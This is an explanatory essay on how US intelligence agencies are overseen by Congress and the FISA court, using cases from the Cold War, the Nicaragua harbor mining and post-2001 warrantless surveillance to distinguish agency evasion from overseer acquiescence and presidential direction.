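# Did US Intelligence Agencies Escape Oversight, or Did Their Overseers Acquiesce?

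## How US intelligence agencies are supervised, and how to tell evasion from acquiescence

Intelligence oversight is the supervision of secret agencies by people who do not run them. In the United States, the overseers are mainly a few dozen members of Congress and a small number of federal judges, who are allowed to see information kept from the public. When a secret program comes to light and people object to it, there are usually two competing accounts of what went wrong. One is that the agency hid the program, or the part that mattered, from its overseers. The other is that the overseers knew enough to object but let the program continue.

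Insiders have supported both explanations, evasion and acquiescence. Divoll drew on two years as the Senate intelligence committee's general counsel to describe, in *The “Full Access Doctrine”*, how presidents withheld information and how Congress's laws and informal deals allowed them to. In 2026, one of the drafters of the 2004 law that reorganized US intelligence wrote in The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* that legislators were "AWOL" on a purge at the office that coordinates the agencies.

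The disagreement matters because the two problems need different remedies. Stricter reporting rules help if agencies conceal things, but not if overseers don't look at what they already receive.

### The agencies and their overseers

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, and three figure in most of the disputes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and carries out most covert action, or secret attempts to influence events in other countries. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, looks for spies and terrorists inside the country alongside its ordinary police work. A Director of National Intelligence coordinates all 18. Jay Clayton has held that post since August 2026, after the Senate confirmed him (CBS News, *Senate confirms Jay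 Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief*, 2026).

The main congressional overseers are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, founded in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, founded in 1977. Before that, subcommittees of the House and Senate Armed Services committees nominally oversaw the CIA and largely trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 study *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The Church and Pike inquiries of 1975 ended that arrangement.

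The intelligence committees can hold hearings, investigate, write legislation and authorize intelligence programs each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026), the Senate committee also handles the confirmation of intelligence leaders outside the Defense Department. The Appropriations committees control the money. Lee Hamilton, who co-led the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, thought the intelligence committees' lack of budget power was a serious weakness, because an overseer without it lacks the clout to change an agency. Congress as a whole can bar agencies from spending on an intelligence activity by denying funds for it, but a worried committee chair needs other members' votes to do so.

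Judges supervise a narrower range of intelligence activity. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, created in 1978, rules in secret on requests for national security surveillance, usually after hearing only the government. Once a year, it also authorizes the collection of foreigners' communications from US companies under a power called Section 702. This collection has hundreds of thousands of foreign targets annually, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The court has no authority over covert actions or interrogations.

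Inspectors general work inside the agencies as auditors and investigators. Congress gave the CIA an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. A 2010 law did the same for the NSA and for the Director of National Intelligence's office. Their reports are mostly secret, but the intelligence committees get them, and for many subjects they are the committees' best source of information independent of the program's own managers. Presidents can disrupt this source by firing inspectors general, and Donald Trump has fired nearly 20 across the government (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*).

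### "Fully and currently informed"

The central legal duty is in the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*. The president must ensure that the two congressional intelligence committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun, and that any illegal activity is reported to them promptly. Under the same section, an activity can begin without the committees' approval.

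The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than cover actions* also directly requires the Director of National Intelligence and the agency heads to inform the committees, but only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting secret sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". But under another provision, nothing in the law authorizes anyone to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. When Congress first adopted the "due regard" qualification in 1980, its report referred to withholding information in "extremely rare circumstances". James Clapper, at his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, interpreted the qualification as letting him decide how to tell the committees about something, but not whether to tell them.

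In practice, the agencies have more discretion than the text of the law suggests. Under a 2017 directive, each agency decides which of its own activities are significant enough to report, and the 14-day reporting deadline starts only after it decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes the procedure. Congress has since narrowed this discretion for "controlled access programs", the compartments that hold the most sensitive intelligence work. An agency head must notify the committees and the party leaders before creating one and, since December 2024, before spending money on a new one.

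None of these sections sets a penalty for failing to report. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that legislators briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the director's office after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The staff of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had accused legislators of leaking. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, and those briefings resumed only under Clayton. The accounts come from unnamed officials, but they fit a legal structure in which Congress depends on the officials who are supposed to supply the information.

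### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

Covert action has stricter rules. The president must sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow the president's decision by up to 48 hours. A finding may not approve an action after the fact or authorize a breach of the Constitution or any statute. The president normally reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts.

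The exception dates from 1980, when Jimmy Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling Congress beforehand. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, was furious, but he proposed that future presidents worried about secrecy could tell a much smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress wrote a version of this into law. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", a president may report a finding only to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders of both chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

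The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets obligations for a president who uses the exception. He must give the eight members written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, he must either open the finding to all committee members or give fresh reasons for not doing so. He must ensure that the other members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it. He must also keep a record of which members were told about the finding and when. A president can also give no advance notice, but must then explain the delay and inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the section does not define.

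Divoll recounts that the Obama administration threatened in March 2010 to veto an intelligence bill that required the general description, among other changes, and that the committees rewrote the bill to satisfy the president. The version in force requires only a description "consistent with the reasons" for withholding the rest. Even from a limited description, ordinary committee members learn that there is something they have not seen, so they can ask questions about it. Divoll, borrowing terms from the legal scholar David Pozen, calls this a shallow secret, as opposed to a deep secret, which outsiders do not know exists.

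These rules cover covert action only, and the legal definition of covert action leaves out activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. A vast surveillance program is therefore not covert action, however secret it may be. For especially sensitive programs of that sort the agencies have a looser custom of briefing the Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees alone. (They have sometimes briefed all eight leaders on such programs too, again without a statute that provides for it.)

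Gang of Four notifications have no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. The practice is older than the committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, it survived because the executive branch kept using it and committee leaders kept accepting it. The agencies defend it by citing the "due regard" phrase, while some critics call it unlawful. The briefings are generally oral, and the 180-day review in the covert action law does not apply to them.

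The most disputed point about both gangs is whether members can do much with the briefings they receive. Jane Harman, a senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that the eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired that committee, said he could not bring legal counsel or subject experts to restricted briefings under George W. Bush, and that the administration and the agencies "called the shots". Defenders answer that a briefed leader can go straight to the president or use the budget to stop a program. Going to the president is a real option, but using the budget is harder than it sounds, because a member who cannot tell colleagues what is wrong with a program will struggle to win their votes against it.

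But committee leaders may not actually be banned from telling their colleagues. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute restricts how leaders share a restricted briefing with their own committee members, and it found cases in which leaders had shared one. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reasonably concluded that leaders stay silent more by convention than by law. So some of the overseers' weakness is a habit they could break, though they might then get fewer briefings. The argument that secrecy requires such small audiences is also not very strong if Divoll is right that even the most closely held programs rarely involve fewer than a hundred executive branch officials.

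### Four words and four questions

*Evasion* here means that an agency keeps an overseer from learning what it does, by staying silent, delaying, or giving a false or incomplete account. *Acquiescence* means that an overseer who has heard enough, and could object, lets a program continue without real scrutiny. An overseer who examines a program and agrees with it has given *informed approval*, which is not a failure of oversight even if much of the public later finds the program appalling.

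*Capture* is a stronger charge than acquiescence, because a captured overseer serves the agency's interests instead of the public's. Congress has long worried about this. The House limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years so that members would not grow too close to the agencies. In 1977 Congress abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, partly because the committee both shaped atomic policy and oversaw the commission that carried it out. Proving capture takes evidence of whose interests a legislator was serving, so showing that the legislator was inattentive is not enough.

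Four questions sort the cases:

1. Who learned of the program, and when?
2. Was the account they got accurate and complete?
3. Could the people who got it do anything about it?
4. What did they do?

If nobody outside the agency knew about an activity, or if overseers heard something false about it, the evidence points to evasion. If overseers heard the truth but had no usable way to object, they were powerless, and the fault lies in the rules. The charge of acquiescence holds only if they knew the truth, could act, and did not look further.

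Suppose an agency buys records of car journeys from a data broker to trace foreign spies. Its director tells the chair of one committee that the records cover 2,000 suspects. The chair asks no questions, and the program runs for two years until a leak shows that the records cover 40 million drivers. The agency has evaded oversight, and the chair's lack of curiosity matters less. If the director had said 40 million at the start, the chair's silence would have been acquiescence. If the chair had instead read the legal opinion, made the agency delete records after 30 days and then agreed, it would have been informed approval.

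The same program can involve acquiescence by one overseer and evasion of another. In the second version of the story, the chair acquiesced, but the rest of the committee never heard about the program, so it was hidden from them. An overseer may also know that a program exists but not much about it. The committees may demand any information they need for their work, including the legal basis for an activity, so a member who knows there is something to ask about and does not ask has partly acquiesced.

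### The president as a third explanation

Both accounts treat the agency and its overseers as the main actors. A third explanation is that they were both following the president. The law makes this plausible because the president signs the findings, decides whether eight legislators or two full committees will see them, and has the basic duty to keep Congress informed. An agency that says nothing to Congress may be obeying an order. Legislators may hold back because they belong to the president's party or because, as Divoll puts it, they fear seeming to object to strength against the country's enemies.

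This explanation is compatible with either of the others. A president can order an evasion, and legislators can acquiesce to a president even if they have no particular regard for the agency. But it calls for a different remedy, because disciplining an agency for obeying the White House will not stop the next White House from giving the same order.

People who disagree about whether overseers acquiesced often disagree about what oversight is for. Some members of Congress see the committees mainly as a check on the president, some as a check on agencies that have their own biases and habits, and some as a board of directors that should make intelligence work better. A legislator with the last view who funds a program and asks how to improve it will consider this informed approval, while a colleague who thinks the job is to restrain the agencies may call it acquiescence. To judge between them,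 it helps to know whether the legislator examined the program's legality and costs or only its performance.

### What would count as evidence

Evasion is easiest to show by comparing what an agency told its overseers with what its staff wrote to one another at the time. The key evidence of acquiescence is an accurate, dated briefing after which overseers asked no questions, did not request the legal opinion and approved the money in a routine vote. Letters of protest and refused requests to consult a lawyer suggest that overseers were powerless. Conditions, changes to a program and occasional refusals suggest that approval was more than a formality. The presidential explanation requires signed orders, or White House instructions about who could attend a briefing. It is weaker if the agency also misled the White House, or continued after a president told it to stop.

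Many of these records are secret, and the public ones are not a representative sample. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service counts five occasions on which a scandal or an intelligence disaster led Congress to investigate seriously, with rather listless supervision in between. Detailed records therefore cluster around programs that went wrong. The public will probably never hear of a bad program that a committee quietly ended in its first month, and a completely successful concealment leaves no public trace. The visible cases therefore understate both good oversight and successful evasion, and nobody outside can say by how much.

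Those who do speak have reasons to slant their accounts. After a leak, it helps a legislator to have been deceived rather than informed, while it helps an agency to have told everyone. Oral briefings without notes make such disputes hard to settle, so the evidence is often thinnest for the programs that agencies confined to the fewest people. The executive branch also has an advantage because it decides what to declassify. It can release a list of who attended a briefing while keeping secret what the briefers said, and a member who wants to dispute the list may not be free to describe the meeting. Reporters, companies and campaign groups, who help check competing accounts in most fields, cannot see the material. The resolution that created the Senate committee allows the Senate to publish classified information over a president's objection, but the Senate had never done so when Divoll wrote,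 more than three decades later.

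## The Cold War record of concealment, incurious legislators and presidential orders

From 1947 until the mid-1970s, the legislators who supervised the CIA were also responsible for the entire defense budget. The agency reported to four small subcommittees, one from each of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in the House and Senate. The fullest account of how they worked is Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008. Snider read classified agency files but did not ask for the intelligence committees' records, so the book mostly describes meetings as CIA officers saw them. For the early years there is often no other record, because hardly anyone else wrote anything down.

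### Four subcommittees and few questions

The chairman and senior minority member of each full committee ran its CIA subcommittee themselves and invited a few colleagues they trusted. Some men sat on two of these subcommittees. Richard Russell of Georgia chaired Senate Armed Services for most of the years from 1951 to 1969 and also belonged to Appropriations. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee had only three members in 1953 and 1954. In those early years, one or two senior aides staffed each subcommittee.

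The congressional subcommittees responsible for the CIA seldom met. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951, and its Appropriations counterpart met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. In 1958 the two held a single joint budget hearing, without a transcript. According to CIA notes, the senators asked nothing about the agency's operations, tactics or finances. Directors saved the most sensitive matters for private talks with individual chairmen, sometimes over breakfast or at the chairman's home. Often the only record of a meeting was a memo by one of the CIA officers present. The subcommittees had no secure storage, so members gave even their own notes to the CIA for safekeeping. Contact grew in the 1960s, from nine meetings with the four subcommittees in 1964 to 34 in 1965, but the Senate Armed Services subcommittee held none in 1971.

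For much of this time the CIA asked for more meetings. Allen Dulles, its director from 1953 to 1961, offered all four committees as much detail as they wanted, with little result. One House aide wondered why the agency bothered when it always got its money. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the CIA's relations with Congress, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen".

This supports the charge of acquiescence, but the agency had its own reasons for wanting meetings. Some senators were proposing a joint intelligence committee with a professional staff, and Dulles urged Russell to hold a meeting as "a good psychological move" against the idea. The CIA was also much more willing to give briefings than to open its files. The General Accounting Office, which audited agencies for Congress, gave up auditing the CIA in 1962 because it could not get meaningful access. After a dispute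 in 1966, Russell invited three members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to his subcommittee's meetings. They soon stopped coming, and one of them, William Fulbright, complained that the CIA never revealed anything significant there.

In April 1956, Mike Mansfield of Montana, the main sponsor of the proposed joint committee, asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, on the Senate floor how often they met with the CIA. Saltonstall replied that they met at least twice a year in Armed Services and once in Appropriations. He said CIA officials were willing to talk, and the difficulty was "our reluctance, if you will, to seek information and knowledge" that he would personally rather not have. Van Wagenen's *Critics and Defenders*, a 1997 article in the CIA's own journal, quotes the same remark and notes that congressional historians call the era one of "benign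 neglect". The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal 59 to 27.

Russell gave the Senate a different picture, saying that he had asked the CIA "very searching questions" about some chilling activities and that the agency had answered every one. If so, he knew what he was supporting. But Richard Helms, who directed the CIA from 1966 to 1973, remembered their conversations as much less searching. Helms would arrive with the documents and start to explain a planned operation. Russell would soon interrupt to ask whether he really thought they ought to do it, and when Helms said yes, Russell would reply, "that's good enough for me". Russell settled for the director's word even though he could have read the documents and had as much power over the CIA as anyone in Congress. This is about the strongest evidence of acquiescence from the period, though it relies on Helms's own account.

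John Stennis of Mississippi, Russell's successor at Armed Services, said in 1971 that if you want an intelligence agency, you have to protect it and "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". He was talking about Laos, where the CIA had been supplying and directing forces fighting the communists since 1962. But he also privately warned Helms that Congress might curb CIA operations around the world unless the agency got out of Laos, and Helms then asked the Nixon administration for permission to end the program. Private pressure like this rarely left a trace, so the overseers may have done somewhat more than the thin record of meetings suggests.

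### What the overseers knew about covert action

Some of these men also knew more than their reputation implies. David Barrett, a professor whose archival study *The CIA and Congress* is one of Snider's main sources, found that senior members repeatedly urged the early directors to undertake more covert action. He also established, partly from an interview with Pforzheimer, that the subcommittees heard about foreign propaganda programs. The subcommittees funded a huge expansion of covert action between 1948 and 1953, and would hardly have done so without some idea of what the money was for.

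The evidence is weaker for the coups of the 1950s. Barrett finds it "thoroughly implausible" that the subcommittees knew nothing of the operation that overthrew Guatemala's elected president in 1954, because members had been pressing the administration to act against him. But no record of a briefing has turned up. None has turned up for the 1953 coup in Iran or the failed effort to help rebels in Indonesia in 1958 either. Snider thinks the leaders probably learned of these operations afterward, which is plausible but is a guess.

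The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which CIA-trained exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba, is better documented. Dulles described the plan to a House Appropriations subcommittee in January and in more detail to a House Armed Services subcommittee on March 10, five weeks before the attack. He told the Armed Services subcommittee that the force numbered about 1,000. Several members asked how it could beat a Cuban army of 200,000, and Dulles answered that the exiles would "light the fuse" for a general uprising. A CIA memo recorded that the subcommittee seemed satisfied. Fulbright, whom President Kennedy had consulted separately, is the only legislator on record as objecting beforehand.

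The House members had asked the right question but accepted a very weak answer. Many in Congress wanted Castro gone, so there was some informed approval, but nobody seems to have tested the assumption that Cubans would rise up against him, on which the whole plan depended. No uprising came, and Castro's forces defeated the exiles within two days of their landing.

The subcommittees could block CIA programs. In 1968, the leaders of the two Appropriations subcommittees cut off CIA money for a program in the South Vietnamese countryside that the Johnson administration wanted to expand. They approved the money for the CIA's program in Laos, and more than 50 senators received some information about it over the years. One of them, Stuart Symington of Missouri, publicly denounced the program as "a secret war" in 1971, although he already knew about it and the CIA had arranged several visits to Laos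 for him.

### Opened letters and the "family jewels"

The case for evasion is strongest for domestic spying. Between 1952 and 1973, CIA officers in New York recorded the senders and recipients of more than 2.7 million letters to and from the Soviet Union, and opened more than 215,000 of them. Postmasters general and chief postal inspectors had agreed to let the agency copy details from the envelopes, but only one inspector, a former CIA officer, clearly knew that it was reading the letters. According to Snider, the congressional subcommittees had known nothing of the domestic abuses that the press exposed in 1974. Van Wagenen contends that the CIA had briefed some members on many of the abuses and that they later developed "selective amnesia", but he gives no names or dates. The two accounts may be compatible if he means briefings in 1973, after the mail opening had ended.

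That year James Schlesinger, briefly the CIA's director, ordered employees to report anything the agency had done that might violate its charter. The resulting 693-page compilation, nicknamed the "family jewels", covered the mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people and plots to kill Castro. William Colby, who was about to become director, privately told four senior legislators about it. Stennis, Symington and Edward Hébert, the chairman of House Armed Services, accepted his assurance that it was all in the past. Only Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House Armed Services intelligence subcommittee, asked to read the document, and he did nothing further with it. The CIA had hidden these activities while they were going on, but the overseers acquiesced once they were told.

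Nedzi lost the chairmanship of the House's 1975 inquiry into the agencies over his silence, after *The New York Times* reported that he had known. Michael Harrington, a fellow Democrat, said that colleagues saw Nedzi as a "co-opted congressman". The evidence doesn't really support this charge of capture. Nedzi had recently led an investigation of the CIA's links to the Watergate burglary, which was the most thorough that any congressional committee had yet carried out into possible wrongdoing by the agency. He had also complained in 1973 that nobody had settled what real congressional oversight should involve, which suggests that he did not know what he was supposed to do with such a document.

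Other agencies concealed at least as much. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI worked to disrupt domestic political groups by methods including forged documents and anonymous letters. The program stayed secret until burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. From 1945 to 1975 the NSA and its predecessor obtained copies of international telegrams from the major US communications companies without a warrant. The volume peaked at 150,000 messages a month.

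### "Rogue elephant" or presidential instrument

Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led the Senate's investigation of the agencies in 1975 and 1976. Early on, he compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant rampaging out of control", an agency that nobody directed. After more than 800 interviews, his committee rejected that description. Its final report, in April 1976, found that the CIA had sometimes broken the law and violated Americans' rights but had generally responded to direction from the executive branch. The committee also blamed Congress, whose overseers knew too little to prevent many of the abuses.

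The parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, went further. Its report described the CIA as "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and his national security adviser, and found that the two men had sometimes forced covert actions on a reluctant agency. The House voted to suppress the report, but *The Village Voice* published a leaked version. Pike was critical of the agency, so this finding carries some weight. But his staff had looked closely at only three recent covert actions, in Italy, Iraq and Angola, and had left the "family jewels" to the Senate. The finding is therefore good evidence about foreign operations but weak evidence about the opening of mail.

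In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson ordered CIA director Richard Helms to find out whether foreign communists were behind the unrest over race and the Vietnam War. The CIA found no credible evidence that they were. The White House insisted that it keep looking, and by 1974 the agency had files on more than 7,000 Americans.

In 1970, Richard Nixon told CIA director Richard Helms to arrange a military coup in Chile before its legislature could confirm Salvador Allende, a Marxist, as president. Helms informed none of the congressional subcommittees that oversaw the CIA. In 1973 he denied to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agency had tried to overthrow Chile's government. He later argued that this committee had no authority over the CIA and that he did not have to reveal secrets to it against the president's orders. Helms evaded Congress, but Nixon had given the orders.

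Presidents also helped keep the overseers weak. Dwight Eisenhower lobbied against Mansfield's joint committee, and in 1958 he criticized Dulles for testifying to Congress far too often.

But presidential orders do not explain everything. The head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff proposed expanding the mail program in 1955, and Helms, then a senior operations manager, approved it. Church's committee counted more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, and found that nobody outside the CIA had reviewed three-quarters of them. It found no document in which Eisenhower or Kennedy authorized the assassination of a foreign leader, only that CIA officers involved in such plots believed they were following wishes from the top. A president may have approved the plots without leaving a record, or officers may have read too much into a hint. When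 the press exposed the domestic spying in December 1974, the story surprised President Ford because the CIA had never told the White House about the "family jewels".

### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

By 1984 the two new intelligence committees had professional staffs, secure offices and a legal right to information. They had also spent years arguing with the Reagan administration about the contras, rebels the CIA was supporting against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress had capped spending on the contras at $24 million for the year. The administration doubted it would get more, so early in 1984 it told the CIA to step up its attacks. The agency helped lay mines in Nicaragua's main harbors to keep shipping away. On April 6, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was responsible.

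The story surprised Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate committee. He wrote to CIA director William Casey that he was "pissed off" that Casey had not kept him informed. Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. Goldwater and the committee's vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, insisted that they had not been told, and that if Casey had mentioned the mining, he had not drawn enough attention to it.

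Casey had raised the mining with the full committee, not just the Gang of Eight, and his account of what he told it seems to have been true but incomplete. Most of the senators considered the mining close to an act of war, and a passing mention in a hearing about a larger program did not convey how serious it was. Casey eventually apologized and conceded that the notification had been inadequate under the circumstances, so his briefings count as evasion.

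The committee bears some of the blame. After two mentions of the mines, a member or staffer should have asked what they were for and who was laying them. The senators were able to act forcefully, but they did so only after a newspaper article drew their attention to the mining. Within four days of the article, the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining, and by October Congress had cut off all money for the contras. Moynihan announced on television that he was resigning as vice chairman and accused the CIA of trying to discredit Goldwater, though he returned after Casey apologized. Goldwater was a Republican who had helped shape the contra program the previous autumn, but party loyalty did not stop him from objecting once he understood what had happened.

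Reagan had already signed a finding that covered the mining, and the White House had expressly authorized the operation. As far as the public record shows, it had not authorized Casey to be vague with the Senate, so presidential orders explain the operation better than they explain the briefing.

The dispute exposed a gap in the rules. Once a finding approved a broad program, the CIA could add much riskier activities without describing them clearly to Congress. Under the Casey Accords, a written agreement that Reagan accepted, each new finding would come with a paper that listed the planned activities and weighed the risks and likely gains of each. The CIA would also tell the committees about later additions that were politically sensitive or had needed the president's approval. These terms addressed vague briefings but relied on a president who was willing to have the committees informed.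 The plainest evasion of the period came in January 1986, when Reagan signed a finding for the secret arms sales to Iran that ordered Casey not to tell the committees.

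## Briefing only a few leaders about warrantless surveillance after 2001

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the NSA collect communications inside the United States without going to the FISA court. Unlike Reagan, who in 1986 had ordered Casey to tell the intelligence committees nothing, Bush let the NSA brief a few of their leaders. The debate since then has therefore been about how much those leaders learned and whether they could have acted on it.

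### What the NSA collected

The program's code name was Stellar Wind, and Congress later called it the President's Surveillance Program. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), it covered the content of phone calls and internet messages, as well as their metadata, or records of who contacted whom and when. The NSA could take content if it had probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was involved in international terrorism. The rule for metadata was much looser, requiring only that one party was abroad or that the NSA did not know any party to be a US citizen. Two phone companies sent the NSA the records of all long-distance and international calls on their networks, in hourly or daily batches, and analysts searched them for numbers in contact with suspected members of al-Qaeda.

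Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), collecting this material from cables inside the country normally required a court order. NSA officials thought the court process was too slow, since an ordinary request took four to six weeks and even an emergency one took at least a day. They also knew the law was an obstacle, because Justice Department lawyers had told the agency in 1999 that FISA did not permit a similar plan to trace contacts through Americans' phone numbers.

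Congress could have changed the law. Soon after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president order such surveillance without a judge's approval. The NSA's general counsel asked the White House on September 20 whether the idea had merit, but the NSA's inspector general found no record of a reply. Officials apparently feared that a public debate would reveal too much.

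Vice President Dick Cheney asked, through the CIA's director, whether the NSA could do more. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, explained what would be useful and technically possible, and Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order authorizing the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the order as lawful on the day he first heard of the program, and President Bush renewed it about every 45 days.

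John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinion alone a month later. Even his supervisor did not know about the program. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies and departments, described two serious omissions. Yoo did not discuss the section of FISA that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also did not mention *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court case that is the usual starting point for disputes between a president's wartime powers and an act of Congress.

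### Who heard about it, and when

In his first order, Bush said he would inform "appropriate" members of Congress once he judged it safe. On October 5, the day after he signed it, he explicitly limited the briefings, according to Emptywheel's *Warrantless Wiretap Memos Timeline*, a chronology on a national security blog. On October 11, Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the NSA with concerns about the president's authority to wiretap. She was probably reacting to an October 2 briefing, when Hayden told her committee that he was using his existing powers more aggressively. She and the three other committee leaders learned of the new program two weeks after her letter.

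| Date | Who learned of the program |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi (House intelligence committee); Bob Graham and Richard Shelby (Senate intelligence committee) |
| December 2001 | Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, who led the Senate subcommittee on defense spending |
| January 31, 2002 | Royce Lamberth, presiding judge of the FISA court |
| May 17, 2002 | Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, his successor |
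| January 29, 2003 | Jay Rockefeller and Jane Harman, the committees' new senior Democrats |
| March 10, 2004 | The whole Gang of Eight, together for the first time |
| March 11, 2004 | Tom DeLay, House majority leader |
| September 2004 | Pete Hoekstra, new chair of the House committee |
| February 3, 2005 | Harry Reid, new Senate minority leader |
| December 2005 | The public, through *The New York Times* |
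| January 9, 2006 | Nearly all the remaining FISA court judges |
| May 17, 2006 | Every member of both intelligence committees |

The NSA gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, according to the five inspectors general. Only 17 of them came before the *Times* story. *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006), a *USA Today* report, summarized a shorter list that the Director of National Intelligence released in May 2006. That list had 30 briefings for 31 members, and half of the briefings took place in the five months after the story appeared. The totals differ mostly because they cover different periods, though the counts for the years before the leak also differ slightly.

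The list of briefings does not support the claim, often made by the administration's defenders after the leak, that the Gang of Eight was briefed regularly. Emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) went through the list name by name and found that the briefings were usually for the leaders of the two intelligence committees, without the party leaders of either chamber. All eight attended the same briefing only once, in March 2004. Altogether, 15 legislators seem to have heard about the program in the four years before the press exposed it.

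Fear of leaks doesn't fully explain why so few leaders were briefed. The NSA had cleared more than 500 people for the program by June 2002 and more than 3,000 by January 2007. An NSA manager could approve the analysts, FBI agents and CIA officers who worked on it, but Hayden needed the White House's permission for each legislator and judge. He even needed it for the NSA's inspector general, who did not get access until August 2002. The NSA's inspector general credits Hayden with pressing the White House to inform the other branches. That account comes from inside the agency and relies heavily on Hayden, but the White House's control over access is well documented.

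The White House briefed the full committees only when it needed the Senate to confirm Hayden, Bush's nominee to run the CIA. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate committee, argued that all his members needed to know about the program before the confirmation hearing. Until then, seven of them had received full briefings and eight had received none, according to Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*. The briefings also helped the administration because legislators who learned classified details could say less in public. "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," a senior Republican aide said, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006).

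### No notes, no staff and no lawyers

Harman described the meetings in *What the CIA didn't say*, published in the Los Angeles Times in July 2009. They took place about once a quarter, in Cheney's office or the White House Situation Room. Hayden went through slides on how the program operated, and the briefers told members that it was legal and producing impressive results. Harman took no notes and did not discuss the meetings with anyone afterward. No one from the Justice Department attended, and she did not know that a single lawyer had written the legal justification. She writes that she had no way to do her own research, and that it did not occur to her that the program operated wholly outside FISA.

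On July 17, 2003, after a briefing, Rockefeller complained to Cheney in a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. The briefing had also reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. Emptywheel points out that the Senate was then moving to ban that kind of data mining. The comparison suggests that Rockefeller had heard something about the bulk records as well as the wiretaps, although the public record doesn't show what the briefers told members about the records.

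Rockefeller's letter is better evidence than Harman's article because he wrote it two years before the leak, when he had no public reputation to defend. But it was a rather weak response, since he recorded his doubts and then, as far as outsiders can tell, kept attending briefings on the same terms. Hayden says that he did more than "flip through slides", that the briefings lasted as long as members wanted, and that nobody ever suggested the NSA should stop.

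The lack of lawyers probably mattered more than the lack of notes. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that took cases to the FISA court, read Yoo's opinion when he gained access to the program around January 2002. He was not a constitutional scholar, but he noticed that it did not cite *Youngstown* and thought from the start that it was legally flawed. A committee lawyer who read it could presumably have noticed the same thing. No public evidence shows that any briefed member saw the opinion before the leak, or asked for it and was refused. Even the NSA, which carried out the program, could not get access to the opinions.

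### What the judges heard

The White House did not plan to tell the FISA court about the program. Baker found out about it by accident, when he noticed a strange passage about phone numbers in a surveillance application and could not find out where the information came from. He concluded the court needed to know. Instead, Ashcroft signed a memo on January 17, 2002, ordering him to file applications "without informing the court" that the program existed, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

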